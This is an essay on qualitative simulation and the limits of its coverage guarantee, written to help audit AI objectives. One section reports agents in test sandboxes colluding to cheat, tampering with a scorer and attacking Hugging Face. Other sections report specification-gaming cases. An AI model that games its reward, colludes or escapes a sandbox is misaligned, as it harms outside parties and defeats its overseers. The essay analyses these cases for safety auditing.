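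The billiard-ball example shows how a numerical simulation can miss a failure that occurs between the values it tries. If the balls are points, B and C collide only when C's speed is exactly 2. A simulation that tries speeds of 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 and so on will show C passing behind B at the first two speeds and ahead of it at the rest, without a collision. Real balls have width, so they would collide over a small range of speeds, but a simulation with large enough steps could still miss that range. QSIM lists the collision without anyone having to pick the right speed.

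Forbus uses the story about the John Hancock building's windows to illustrate the same problem, but introduces it with "It is said", and the story is probably wrong. *John Hancock Tower*, a project page by SGH, the engineering firm that investigated the breakage, traces the fractures to the design of the double-pane glass units. According to *The Mystery Of The Crashing Curtain-Wall* (1999), a gag order kept the parties from releasing the facts for 17 years, which led to many theories and myths.

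If the fault was in the glass units, a finer simulation of the wind would probably not have found it, and neither would a complete list of behaviors from a model that included only the wind and the building's shape.

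## Spurious behaviors and why some cannot be removed

De Kleer and Brown conjectured in 1984 that simulators like theirs list only real behaviors. Kuipers disproved this two years later with an example from introductory physics, a block on a spring that slides back and forth on a frictionless surface.

### The frictionless spring

The model has three quantities: the block's position X, measured from the point where the spring is relaxed, its velocity V and its acceleration A. V is the rate of change of X, A is the rate of change of V, and

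A = −f(X)

where f is an unknown rising function with f(0) = 0. In other words, the spring always drives the block back toward the rest point, and does so harder the farther away the block is. At the start, the block is at the rest point and moving right at speed V*.

For most of the first cycle, QSIM finds only one possible next state. The block slows down, stops at some farthest point on the right, returns through the rest point, stops on the left and heads back again. At this stage X is rising toward 0, A is falling toward 0, and V is rising toward V*. X and A must reach 0 together because f ties them to each other. No constraint says when V reaches V*, so QSIM branches:

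| When V reaches V* | What QSIM lists |
|---|---|
| At the same moment as X reaches 0 | The block is back in its starting state, and the oscillation is steady |
| Not by the time X reaches 0 | V peaks below V*, and the oscillation shrinks |
| Before X reaches 0 | V passes V* and peaks above it, and the oscillation grows |

Only the steady oscillation is possible. To see why, define the energy of a block of unit mass as

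E = ½V² + F(X), where F(X) = ∫₀ˣ f(y) dy

Its rate of change is

dE/dt = V·A + f(X)·V = −V·f(X) + f(X)·V = 0

So E never changes. Since F(0) = 0, the energy at the rest point is ½V², and the block must pass through that point at the same speed every time. This holds for any f, so the swings cannot grow or shrink in any spring that matches the model.

QSIM misses this because its states are imprecise and it checks them one step at a time. Suppose f(X) = X and V* = 2, so the block really swings between −2 and 2 with an energy of 2. On the way back from the left, the qualitative state says only that X is between its left extreme and 0, that V is between 0 and V*, and which way each is changing. All of these numerical states fit that description:

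| Position | Velocity | Energy | Speed on reaching the rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| −1.9 | 1.9 | 3.61 | 2.69 |

The block can pass through only the first one. A numerical simulator also works one step at a time, but it tracks exact position and velocity, which determine the energy, so it finds the steady oscillation. Kuipers notes that even the complete history of qualitative states would not contain enough information to do the same.

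The problem gets worse as the run continues. If the first cycle ends with a higher speed V₁, the speed at the end of the second may be below V*, equal to V*, between V* and V₁, equal to V₁, or above V₁. The list therefore includes springs whose swings grow for a few cycles, shrink for a few and then grow again. An auditor who asks whether the block can ever swing farther than it did the first time will get many false alarms.

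### Impossible for the model, or only for the real system

The growing spring is impossible for every equation that fits the model. Other alarms are impossible only for the particular system that the auditor has in mind. Hall (1988), in *Spurious Behaviors in Qualitative Prediction*, treats these as separate types of error. One of Hall's examples is an object whose acceleration depends on its speed:

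a = 1 + v − v²

For positive speeds, a has a maximum of 1.25, at v = ½. QSIM represents the equation as a = 1 + v − M+(v), which specifies only that the subtracted term increases with v. QSIM then lists a behavior in which the acceleration grows without limit. The original equation rules this out, but M+(v) could also stand for ½v, which gives a = 1 + ½v, and this does grow without limit. The behavior is therefore not spurious, because the model is loose enough to permit it. Hall says that such a prediction is not an error if the simulator never had the exact equation.

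A better simulator could remove the growing spring, but removing the unlimited acceleration would break the coverage guarantee, because some system that fits the model does behave that way. The auditor can rule it out only by adding more of what they know to the model. Alarms like this will probably be common in audits of AI objectives, since designers often know which way one thing affects another but not by how much.

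### Filters and what they assume

Researchers have found several more sources of spurious behaviors since 1986. Yılmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, regard these discoveries as good news for users, because a proof that a behavior contradicts the model can be turned into a filter that deletes that behavior.

If the modeler adds the spring's total energy as a constant quantity, QSIM lists only the steady oscillation. Kuipers could not see how a program would derive such a constraint for an arbitrary mechanism. In 1992, Fouché and Kuipers published a filter based on kinetic energy that removes this class of spurious behavior.

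Some spurious states appear because a variable occurs twice in an equation. If A + Z = A, then Z must be zero, but when A is positive, the signs alone allow Z to be positive, negative or zero. *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems* (de Jong, 2004) gives a less obvious example, a spring whose force is −k(x − x³), with k positive. When x is greater than 1, x³ is greater than x, so the force is positive. QSIM treats x and x³ as separate quantities, both above 1, and cannot determine which is larger, so it lists all three signs for the force. Writing the force as −k·x·(1 − x²) removes the two spurious signs, because 1 − x² is negative when x is greater than 1.

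Hall suggests another fix for equations like y′ = y − y². Here y's rate of change is one increasing function of y minus another, a description that allows almost any behavior. But y − y² rises until y = ½ and falls afterward, so the modeler can use an increasing function (M+) below ½ and a decreasing one (M−) above it. Hall simulated this version by hand and found all the behaviors that fit the constraints, and no others.

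Other filters rely on a complete state normally having only one future. If we plot the spring's position against its velocity, the block's path cannot cross itself, because the crossing point would then have two futures. A path that has begun to spiral outward cannot turn inward without crossing its earlier track, so this filter rules out oscillations that alternate between growing and shrinking. Ruling out oscillations that always grow still requires the energy argument. The filter is much weaker when a state has three or more independent quantities, because a path in three dimensions can go around its earlier track.

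The same principle applies to another of Hall's examples, a rock falling through air. QSIM lists a behavior in which the rock reaches its terminal velocity at a definite moment and keeps that velocity from then on. If the equations are smooth enough, the rock can only approach that velocity without reaching it. But a block sliding on a rough table does stop at a definite moment, because friction does not fade as the block slows down. An auditor has to know which kind of system the model describes before using the filter.

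In 1998, Say published a filter based on L'Hôpital's rule from calculus. For example, a car's average speed times the elapsed time equals the distance covered. At the start, time and distance are both zero, so any average speed satisfies this constraint. L'Hôpital's rule compares the rates at which distance and time are increasing, and gives the correct value, which is the car's actual speed at that moment.

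A filter can also delete real behaviors if its assumptions are wrong. De Jong describes two tanks, one draining into the other, both empty when water starts to run into the upper one. The net flow into the lower tank rises to a peak, after which QSIM lists it as falling, staying constant or rising again. If each tank drains in proportion to its contents, the second derivative at the peak is negative, so the flow can only fall. Kuipers and Chiu built a filter on this idea in 1987, assuming that the curvature of the model's unknown functions is negligible.

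Hall gives a case in which this assumption fails. Let B = X² − A, with X = 10 − t² and A = −2t². Then

B = t⁴ − 18t² + 100

B stops falling at t = 3, when it reaches 19, and then rises. The filter leaves out the curvature of X², and the result is that B must keep falling. The filter therefore deletes the branch in which B rises, even though that branch is the real behavior.

### Adding numerical ranges

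Designers often know some numerical bounds, such as that a tank holds between 6 and 7 liters. Semi-quantitative simulators use this knowledge, as the extension of QSIM did in the billiard-ball example. Kuipers and Daniel Berleant published the first one for QSIM, called Q2, in 1988. For each listed behavior, Q2 attaches a range to every landmark and an upper and lower bound to every unknown function, then works out what these imply for the other quantities. It deletes the behavior if some quantity has no possible value left.

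In one behavior, water flows from tank A into tank B until B overflows. Suppose A starts with 9 to 11 liters, B starts empty and can hold 6 to 7, and each liter adds between 1 and 1.1 units of pressure in either tank. When B is full, A has at most 11 − 6 = 5 liters and so at most 5.5 units of pressure, while B has at least 6. Water would then be flowing from B to A, but the behavior requires it to still be flowing into B. No values in these ranges satisfy both conditions, so the overflow cannot happen.

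Without the ranges, the overflow was a real possibility, because the model allowed tank B to be very small. Ranges can therefore remove alarms caused by a loose model as well as spurious ones. Later programs get tighter results from the same information. Q3 adds time-points between those QSIM created, and NSIM calculates upper and lower curves for each quantity over time.

The conclusions apply only to systems within the ranges. If tank B really holds 4 liters, the deleted overflow can happen after all.

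### Three impossibility results

Cem Say and Levent Akın proved in 2003 that no collection of filters, however large, can remove every spurious behavior. Any simulator that has the coverage guarantee and accepts the full range of QSIM models, whether or not it is based on QSIM, will list spurious behaviors for some of them.

Say and Akın's proof uses David Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, which asks for a general method to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Say and Akın showed how to turn any such equation into a QSIM model that is consistent only if the equation has a solution. A simulator with coverage and no spurious behaviors would list at least one behavior for each consistent model and none for the others, so it would solve Hilbert's problem.

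Yılmaz and Say give a version of this construction that needs only one set of constraints. Take the equation x² − 2y² = 0, and look for solutions in which neither number is zero. The steps are:

- Build exact numbers. If a positive quantity satisfies ONE × ONE = ONE, it must be 1, and ONE + ONE gives 2.
- Add constants x and y of unknown size, and use addition and multiplication constraints to require that x² − 2y² = 0.
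- Build the waves sin t, sin(xt) and sin(yt). Each is the motion of a frictionless spring with an exactly specified stiffness.
- Add a quantity F with F · sin t = sin²(xt) + sin²(yt), and forbid F from becoming infinite.

The run ends at t = π, when sin t first returns to zero. At that moment, sin(xt) is zero only if x is an integer, and likewise for y. If either is not an integer, the right-hand side is positive as sin t approaches zero, so F would have to become infinite. For example, x = √2 and y = 1 satisfy the polynomial equation, but the right-hand side is about 0.93 at t = π.

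The simulator runs four times, once for each combination of signs for x and y. Because √2 is irrational, the equation has no solution in nonzero integers, and all four lists should be empty. A person can see this immediately, but no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether such a solution exists. A simulator with coverage may delete a behavior only if it is impossible, so for some equations without solutions it will list an impossible behavior.

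The theorem does not identify one spurious behavior that every simulator must list. A programmer could add a special rule for x² − 2y² = 0, but the simulator would still fail on some other equation. The theorem also does not show that an ordinary model of a tank or a spring has any spurious behavior that filters cannot remove.

Yılmaz and Say then asked whether a simulator could avoid the problem by accepting a narrower range of models. Most of their proofs use models with several operating regions, each with its own constraints. *Computability-Theoretic Limitations of Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz, 2005) gives the example of a bouncing ball whose velocity flips from downward to upward when it hits the floor. With enough regions, a model can imitate a simple computer. Each instruction of a program becomes a region, and quantities store the program's numbers. To add 1 to a number, a clock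 quantity rises from 0 to 1 and the stored number rises with it, then the model moves to the next instruction's region. The region for the end of the program contains a contradiction, so the model is consistent only if the program runs forever. No algorithm can decide this for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable.

Yılmaz and Say proved that a simulator with coverage must list spurious behaviors for some models even under any one of these sets of restrictions:

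| Constraints allowed | Other restrictions |
|---|---|
| Addition, constant | None |
| Addition, constant, multiplication | No negative numbers, and an exact starting value for every quantity |
| Addition, constant, derivative | No quantity may jump between regions |
| Addition, constant, derivative, multiplication | Only one region |

None of these sets includes M+ or M−, so vaguely specified functions are not the cause. The results also apply to semi-quantitative simulators, because they accept everything QSIM accepts. A very weak language would avoid the problem, but Yılmaz and Say point out that it may also be useless. For example, a simulator that could not distinguish negative numbers from the rest would always output that everything is possible.

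The table does not cover every kind of model. For example, the frictionless spring needs only derivatives and one M− constraint in a single region, and none of these proofs rules out a simulator that avoids spurious behaviors on all models of that kind.

*Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won’t Go Away* (2007), by Taşdemir and Say, asks for less. Perhaps one simulator could at least delete every behavior that someone can prove to be spurious. Taşdemir and Say show that it could not, provided the simulator has coverage, gives some answer within a finite time, and never withdraws a behavior that it has already printed. (QSIM can break the last condition if it prints while still running, because it may later find that every continuation of a printed state is impossible.)

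For any such simulator Q, the proof uses a model that contains a simulation of Q working on that same model. If Q rejects the model, the model ends normally, so it was consistent and Q has deleted a real behavior, which violates coverage. Q must therefore accept the model, but the model then runs into a contradiction, so the behavior Q listed is spurious. The argument resembles Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove every true statement. Even if Q were programmed to recognize this model, it would still have to list the behavior.

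Almost any other sufficiently capable simulator can reject this particular model, which suggests running two simulators when both have coverage. Every real behavior must then appear in both lists, so if the simulators use the same landmarks, the auditor can safely delete any behavior that appears in only one list.

Taşdemir and Say also prove that, for infinitely many inconsistent models, the number of steps needed to find the contradiction grows exponentially with the size of the model. A simulator with a practical time limit has to list the spurious behaviors of these models, even though one that ran longer could delete them.

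All these models are highly artificial. Taşdemir and Say admit that no sensible user would submit theirs, and Yılmaz and Say write that people with such precise models would not use a qualitative simulator anyway. In their view, users are really annoyed by the removable kind of spurious behavior. This argument is convincing for tanks and springs but a little less so for AI agents that work with software, where exact counters and conditional jumps are very common. However, an auditor would usually leave such details out of a qualitative model.

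### Testing each alarm

No simulator can rule out every false alarm in advance, so an auditor has to investigate alarms one at a time. People who check software face the same difficulty and have a standard procedure for it, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A checker replaces the program with a simplified version that tracks only a few facts, then looks for a path that leads to an error. If it finds one, it tests whether the original program can follow that path. If the original cannot, the checker uses the reason why to choose another fact to track, then searches again.

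For example, suppose a program locks a file if x is positive, does some work that leaves x unchanged, and then unlocks the file if x is positive. A simplified version that ignores x contains a path on which the program locks the file and never unlocks it. The real program cannot follow that path, because x would have to be positive at the first test but not at the second. The checker removes this false alarm by making the simplified version track whether x is positive.

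An auditor can treat a list of behaviors in much the same way. The first step is to look for a witness by choosing particular functions and starting values that fit the model and running a numerical simulation. This can end in several ways:

| What the auditor finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A witness that the real system could match | Treat the alarm as real and change the objective or the system |
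| A witness that fits the model but not the real system | Add the missing fact, such as a numerical range, and run the simulator again |
| A proof that no witness exists | Add the constraint or filter that the proof supplies, and run the simulator again |
| Neither a witness nor a proof | Leave the alarm in the list |

For the growing spring, the auditor would try several functions for f and find that the block always returns to the rest point at its original speed. These trials do not prove the alarm is false, but they suggest looking for something that stays constant, which leads to the energy argument. Once the auditor adds energy to the model, the alarm disappears and the coverage guarantee still holds.

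The procedure may never finish, because each round can produce new alarms, and the impossibility results show that no method can settle all of them for every model. An audit that leaves a few alarms unresolved can still usefully conclude that the system can fail only in those particular ways, if at all.

If the auditor deletes a leftover alarm because it looks far-fetched, without proving that it is impossible, the real system may still behave that way. Finding no failure in the rest of the list then no longer proves that the system won't fail.

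Deleting behaviors because they are unlikely is also a poor choice when an AI system is involved. If nobody interferes, tank B ends up exactly full only by coincidence. But if an agent controls the tap and its objective rewards an exactly full tank, this result may well be the usual one.

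## Missed behaviors and the limits of the guarantee

An auditor who investigates every flagged behavior and removes none without proof can still approve an objective that fails. The list is guaranteed to cover only systems that match the model, so any other system can behave in ways the list omits. The list can also describe a real behavior so coarsely that nobody can tell it from a harmless one. Both kinds of missed behavior are more dangerous than spurious ones because nothing on the list prompts anyone to investigate them.

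### Systems outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to quantities that change smoothly and turn around finitely many times in any bounded period. Kuipers excludes functions like t² sin(1/t), which changes direction infinitely often as t approaches zero. Few physical quantities do this, but simple models of them can. In one such model, a ball's first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before. The ball bounces infinitely many times in 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 seconds and then lies still. QSIM lists the bounces one at a time, so its list never reaches the point where the ball is at rest.

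Software often breaks the smoothness condition. A file either exists or doesn't, and a score can go from 0 to 100 in one step. QSIM allows a jump only at a transition the modeler has written, so the auditor has to know in advance where every jump can happen.

The theorem also requires an ordinary differential equation, in which rates of change depend only on present values. Many control systems react to old measurements. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and suppose a controller corrects the error like this, with time in minutes:

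x′(t) = −2x(t)

A qualitative model replaces 2x with an unknown rising function that is zero when x is zero. QSIM then lists one behavior, in which x shrinks toward zero and never overshoots. But if the thermometer's readings arrive a minute late, the true equation is

x′(t) = −2x(t − 1)

If the room has been 1 degree too warm for at least a minute when the controller starts, it is 1.5 degrees too cold a minute and a half later. About two minutes after that, it is 2.1 degrees too warm, and the swings keep growing. An auditor who left out the delay would have wrongly claimed to prove that the room can never get too cold.

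### Behaviors that the list merges

Sometimes the real behavior is on the list of predicted behaviors but looks the same as a different one. With fixed landmarks, for example, a growing oscillation can look the same as one that is dying out. Kuipers cites de Kleer and Daniel Bobrow's description of a spring with friction, in which the behavior is represented as a loop that would fit growing swings equally well.

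The list covers the real spring's behavior here, so the theorem holds. But an auditor who wants to check that the swings never grow cannot write that statement, because the model has no name for the size of the previous swing.

The swings also merge in QSIM if an auditor turns off new landmarks to get a finished list. Kuipers describes another way to shorten the list that has a similar effect. Where a quantity can rise and fall in any order, his method replaces all the possibilities with one abstract state. This helps if the order doesn't matter. But suppose an objective rewards a pump controller for every rise in a tank's water level. The controller then earns more by letting the level drop and raising it again than by holding it steady, and the abstract state would not distinguish between the two.

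### Filters that remove real behaviors

Filters can remove real behaviors, and the loss is harder to notice than when a run is unfinished. Hall's example showed that Kuipers and Chiu's curvature filter can do this. *Limitations Imposed by the Sign-Equality Assumption in Qualitative Simulation* (Say, 1997) worked out which tanks the filter is safe for.

Water runs at a steady rate into an upper tank, which drains into a lower one. Let B be the amount in the lower tank and g(B) its outflow, where g is a rising function. The second derivative of the outflow is

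g′(B) · B″ + g″(B) · (B′)²

When the net flow into the lower tank peaks, B″ is zero and B′ is positive. The filter gives the outflow's second derivative the same sign as B″, so it sets that derivative to zero too. This is correct only if g″(B) = 0, which means that the graph of outflow against amount does not curve at that point.

Water leaves through a hole in the bottom of a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth. In an upright cylinder, depth is proportional to the amount of water B, so the outflow is g(B) = c√B. The graph of this function curves everywhere, so the filter's assumption is false for every upright cylinder. The graph is straight over some range only if the tank narrows toward the top over that range, with a cross-sectional area inversely proportional to the square root of the height. De Jong's tanks, which drain in proportion to their contents, would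 need this odd shape.

The filtered list might still be right for a particular cylinder, but it no longer proves anything about cylinders in general. Another of Say's examples has two connected tanks, with water entering the first and draining from the second. Here the filter requires the second tank's pressure and outflow to both have zero curvature at the same moment. Pressure is proportional to depth and outflow to the square root of depth, so no smoothly shaped tank can meet this requirement.

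Avoiding optional filters does not remove the risk entirely, because one of QSIM's standard filters also contained a mistake. Say (1998), in *Improved Infinity Filtering in Qualitative Simulation*, found it with a model of someone pulling a small rock straight up next to a lamppost. Let h be the height of the lamp, d the rock's distance from the post, and Y the rock's height. The shadow falls at a distance X from the point where the rock left the ground, and

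X · (h − Y) = d · Y

If the lamp is 4 meters high and the rock is 1 meter from the post, the shadow is 3 meters from the point directly below the rock when the rock is 3 meters high, and 39 meters from it when the rock is 3.9 meters high. As the rock approaches the lamp's height, this distance approaches infinity.

QSIM checks the directions of change with the product rule:

X · (h − Y)′ + (h − Y) · X′ = (d · Y)′

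When the rock reaches the lamp, the first term is negative, because X is positive and h − Y is falling. In the second term, h − Y is zero, and QSIM treated zero times anything as zero. The left side therefore came out negative while the right side was positive, so QSIM deleted the state. No other state could follow, so QSIM returned an empty list for a model that has a solution. QSIM was wrong to treat the second term as zero, because X′ is infinite at this moment and zero times infinity need not be zero. Say's correction skips the check in such cases, which restores coverage.

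This mistake was in the version of QSIM that Kuipers described in a 1994 book, eight years after he published the proof. An empty list is easy to notice, but if the same mistake had deleted only one of several branches, an auditor would probably have missed it.

### Wrong constraints, even for a tank

In the standard model of a tank, the outflow rises with the amount of water (an M+ relation), and an empty tank has no outflow. If there is no inflow, QSIM lists one behavior: the tank drains until it is empty. A tank with its drain hole in the side, 10 centimeters above the floor, does not obey this model. The water drains to 10 centimeters and stays there. Below the hole, the amount can vary while the outflow stays at zero, which M+ does not allow. An auditor who used the standard model would wrongly conclude that this tank is certain to empty.

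Kuipers defines another constraint, S+, for relationships that are flat outside a certain range, so the model is easy to fix if the modeler notices where it is wrong.

The standard model also includes tanks that nobody could build. Say points out that in a real tank with a hole in the bottom, the outflow rises infinitely steeply as the first water arrives, so only some of the functions M+ allows can describe real tanks. For example, M+ allows an outflow proportional to the amount of water, but this would require an infinitely wide floor. Such a tank would take forever to empty, whereas a cylinder empties in a finite time, so QSIM can't determine from the standard model whether emptying ever finishes. Including impossible tanks is a less serious error than excluding the tank with a hole in its side, because it can only add behaviors to the list, while the exclusion removes a real one.

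A modeler can also rule out real behaviors by choosing landmarks. Taşdemir (2007), in *Blind Spots of Qualitative Simulators*, explains that a quantity with the landmarks 0, max and ∞ can never be negative. If the flow from tank A to tank B has only 0 and ∞ as landmarks, the simulator won't list any behavior in which water runs back into A.

Measurements can expose wrong constraints. Kuipers describes a program called SQUID that compares a stream of observations with a model's predictions and rejects the model if they contradict each other. A single observation of water standing below the hole would be enough to reject the tank model. However, an auditor checking an objective before anyone builds the system may have no measurements.

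### What the model leaves out

Correct constraints connect only the quantities in the model. Kuipers calls this a closed-world assumption, under which anything the modeler does not explicitly include is excluded. *Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation* (Forbus, 1988) gives the example of a pot of water on a stove. A simulator can list the water heating up and boiling, but people don't normally ask what would happen if the stove suddenly vanished. Every simulation holds some background facts fixed, such as the stove's existence, and also leaves out things the modeler never thought to name.

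This is usually fine in physics, because objects such as stoves don't vanish. It is more of a problem with objectives, where I think omissions are the most important source of missed behaviors.

An engineer can safely leave out an influence that matters only by rare coincidence, but a system that searches for high scores may use that influence every time, as with the exactly full tank. Auditing also has a selection effect, because if the designers change the objective until no listed behavior exploits it, any remaining unintended solution must involve something the list left out or merged.

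Omissions are also the hardest errors to detect. An auditor can look for other errors by checking the mathematics, the program, or the constraints against known facts. When the model omits something, the run still finishes, the constraints are consistent, and the theorem holds.

Some unintended solutions do not depend on anything missing from the model. The boat that circled to collect power-ups used an ordinary feature of its game, which any reasonable model would include. But a model based on textbook mechanics would leave out the simulator bug that the walking robot used to slide along the ground. Nobody seems to have counted how many known cases are of each kind.

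### A circuit that picked up radio signals

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an unintended solution that used something nobody had named. Layzell built a circuit board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best designs, searched for a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times per second without a capacitor. The computer tested each design on the physical board.

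Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell rewarded any strong output signal, even noise. The reward was higher if the signal's frequency was steady and close to the target. This extra reward applied only above 60 cycles per second, so that the 50-cycle hum of the British mains would not qualify.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

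A list derived from a model of only the transistors and their connections could not have included this solution, because that model contains no radio signals to amplify. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but not radio signals. Other circuits relied on even less likely features of their surroundings. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, and others when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

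Bird and Layzell argue that simulations will generally miss such solutions, because experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant. The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but not that it is common. The algorithm worked directly on physical hardware with very few restrictions, which gave it unusually many ways to use its surroundings.

### AI agents outside their sandboxes

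In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in separate sandboxes, computing environments designed to isolate them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it.

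Suppose an auditor had modeled one agent working on one task in a sealed sandbox and listed its possible behaviors. The list might have included some ways of cheating on the task. It could not have included the attack, which involved other agents and another company's computers, because nothing in the auditor's model could leave the sandbox. Unlike the radio signals, these were not hard to think of, since anyone who tests hacking skills knows that a sandbox can fail.

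A model that allowed the sandbox to open might still not have been enough to explain the attack. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a general way to cheat within hours, but wrongly believed, based on a paper about the test, that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious. If the real scorer would have accepted the simpler cheat, the attack gave them no advantage in score, and an auditor ranking behaviors by the real objective would have had no reason to put it near the top. To explain the attack, the model would also need to include what the agents believed about the scorer.

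The agents' written reasoning may not reveal their real motives. The point about beliefs depends on those motives, but the problem with the closed sandbox does not.

### What broader models add

An auditor can respond by including more in the model, without having to foresee everything an agent might do outside its sandbox. A branch can end where the model's constraints stop applying. If the auditor treats each such ending as an alarm, "the agent gets out" is a useful entry, even though the list doesn't cover what happens next.

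Libraries of known mechanisms can also help. Kuipers describes programs that assemble a model from such a library, so the model may include boiling even if the designer forgets it. Another program, MIMIC, monitors a machine by tracking several rival models at once, including models of possible faults. This helps with a problem seen in accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators can stay fixed on one explanation until it is too late. Auditors could similarly build separate models of the same AI system, in the hope that one includes something the others omit.

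Layzell's experiments provide evidence for and against extending a model, which works well when someone knows what to add. When a simulation included the oscilloscope as a resistance, the simulated circuit worked, as the real one did. But a simulation of the successful oscillators did not oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the physical circuit.

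An auditor could add a quantity for "anything else" and let it push every other quantity in any direction. This would cover many unknown influences, but it would make almost every sequence of states possible, so the list would be useless. Smaller additions also lengthen the list. When Forbus let an agent turn the knobs and move the pot in a small model of a kitchen, the number of states rose from 25 to 244, but the stove still could not vanish in any of them.

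## Adding the agent's actions, and the size of the list

An ordinary envisionment lists what a system does if nobody intervenes. It includes water heating up on a stove that is on and water staying cold on a stove that is off, but no path leads from one case to the other because the physics doesn't include turning the knob. An auditor needs those paths because an AI system satisfies its objective by acting.

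One approach is to give a planning program physical knowledge. Forbus describes a program by Hogge that translated qualitative models into planning rules. To keep the translation manageable, it assumed that pushing a quantity in a direction always moves it that way, so the planner would have accepted a plan to bail out a sinking ocean liner with a teaspoon. The planner could work out how to fill a pot and how to boil a full one, but not how to do one after the other. When Hogge added the rules needed for this, the planner exhausted the machine's resources before finding a plan.

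Forbus did the reverse and put actions into the simulator. The result is called an action-augmented envisionment.

### How actions enter the graph

Forbus starts from the background facts that an ordinary simulation holds fixed, and separates those an agent could change from those it could not. In a kitchen, the agent can change the knob settings and the location of the pot, but not the existence of the stove. If F is the set of fixed facts and E(…) is the ordinary envisionment for a given background, the states of the new graph are

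⋃ E(p ∪ F), over every consistent combination p of the changeable facts

The program makes an ordinary envisionment for each arrangement of the knobs and the pot, then pools the states. This works because the processes in Forbus's models have conditions that depend on the arrangement. For example, heat flows from the stove to the water only if the pot is on the stove and the knob is on.

The program keeps the physical transitions within each ordinary envisionment and then adds the actions. The modeler defines each action by the objects it needs, the facts it removes and the facts it adds. For example, moving the pot from the counter to the stove removes "the pot is on the counter" and adds "the pot is on the stove". For every state in which the action is possible, the program makes these changes and looks for matching states in the pool. If several match, it prefers those reached without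 a sudden jump in any quantity, and among these it keeps the ones that share the most facts with the old state. This prevents the pot from filling with water just because someone moved it.

An action can still have several results. Suppose the pressure in a boiler is rising when a safety valve opens. The escaping steam lowers the pressure while the boiling water raises it, so the pressure may keep rising, hold steady or fall. Forbus considers all three legitimate. But the state with the pressure still rising is the most similar to the old one, so the program's rule might delete the other two, depending on how it counts shared facts.

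The coverage theorem does not settle this because it is about physical change in QSIM, and Forbus gives no similar proof for actions. Forbus was still building test cases to check whether the rule was good enough. An auditor would be safer keeping all three results and accepting a longer list.

Forbus also makes two simplifying assumptions. One is that the agent takes at most one action at a time. In principle this doesn't limit what can be modeled, because the modeler can define a compound action, such as turning two keys at once. But if two agents have ten actions each, letting them act together raises the number of possible moves from 20 to 120.

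The other assumption is that actions never coincide with physical transitions. This is reasonable if actions are quick compared with physical changes. For example, the water in a kettle hardly cools while someone carries it to the teapot. The modeler can represent a slow action, such as gradually opening a valve, as a series of small steps or as a physical process that the agent starts.

However, this assumption also prevents the agent from acting in a state that lasts only an instant, which could mislead an auditor. Suppose an agent is filling a tank that bursts if the water rises past the brim, and the agent's objective rewards an exactly full tank. While the tap is running, the water is exactly at the brim for only an instant, so the agent cannot close the tap then. The list therefore omits the behavior that best satisfies the objective, which is stopping the water at the brim. If the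 modeler has the tap close gradually, the list includes this behavior, because the flow can reach zero just as the water reaches the brim.

### Every plan as a path

A plan is a sequence of actions and waits. Each state in the graph has an edge for every action the agent can take there and every physical change that can come next, so carrying out a plan means following a path through the graph. This is why Forbus writes that the graph represents "the result of executing all possible plans" and suggests using it for safety analysis. In a 1988 workshop version of the paper, Forbus makes the stronger claim that it could be "invaluable" for this purpose.

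Forbus has power plants in mind, where the physics is complicated and a badly timed action can cause a disaster, but operators mostly just flip switches and open or close valves. If the model and the action transitions are right and no path leads to an unsafe state, then no sequence of these actions does either. "All possible plans" means all plans made from the actions the modeler defined. For example, the agent in Forbus's kitchen can move the pot and flip switches, but it cannot tip the pot over because that action isn't defined.

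The agent chooses only some of the branches in the graph. Forbus compares planning in such a graph to a game in which the agent controls the actions and Nature controls the physics, although Nature has no goals and the players do not take strict turns. Physical changes can undo what the agent has achieved. If the agent turns off the stove as soon as the water boils, the water cools, and an objective checked an hour later is no longer met. So a path to a high-scoring state, if it is not spurious, shows that the agent might reach that state, but not that it can guarantee reaching it or staying there.

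### The kitchen experiment

When the paper came out, Forbus had tested the program on one example, a kitchen with a table, a faucet, a stove and a movable pot. The goal is to have boiling water in the pot. The faucet supplies unlimited water and the stove unlimited heat whenever their knobs are on.

The full graph has 244 situations and 1,054 transitions, of which 78 are physical and 976 are actions. The program then grouped similar situations, which left 21 states and 76 transitions, 10 of them physical.

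Forbus compares this with a worst case. The ordinary envisionment has 25 states, the model includes 12 further choices with two options each, and the pot can be in three places:

25 × 2¹² × 3 = 307,200

The actual graph contains less than 0.1% of this number of situations, because most combinations are contradictory. For example, the place under the faucet cannot be clear if the pot is there. The agent controls only two knobs and the pot's location, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 arrangements, with about 20 situations each.

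A simple search program found correct plans in the graph. In one, the agent fills the pot, moves it to the stove, heats it until there is steam, turns off the stove and puts the pot back on the counter. The goal is met once there is steam, so an agent that stopped then would satisfy it equally well but leave the burner on. The graph includes this behavior too, since nothing forces the agent to do more. The kitchen example therefore has at least one unintended solution, though Forbus was not looking for any.

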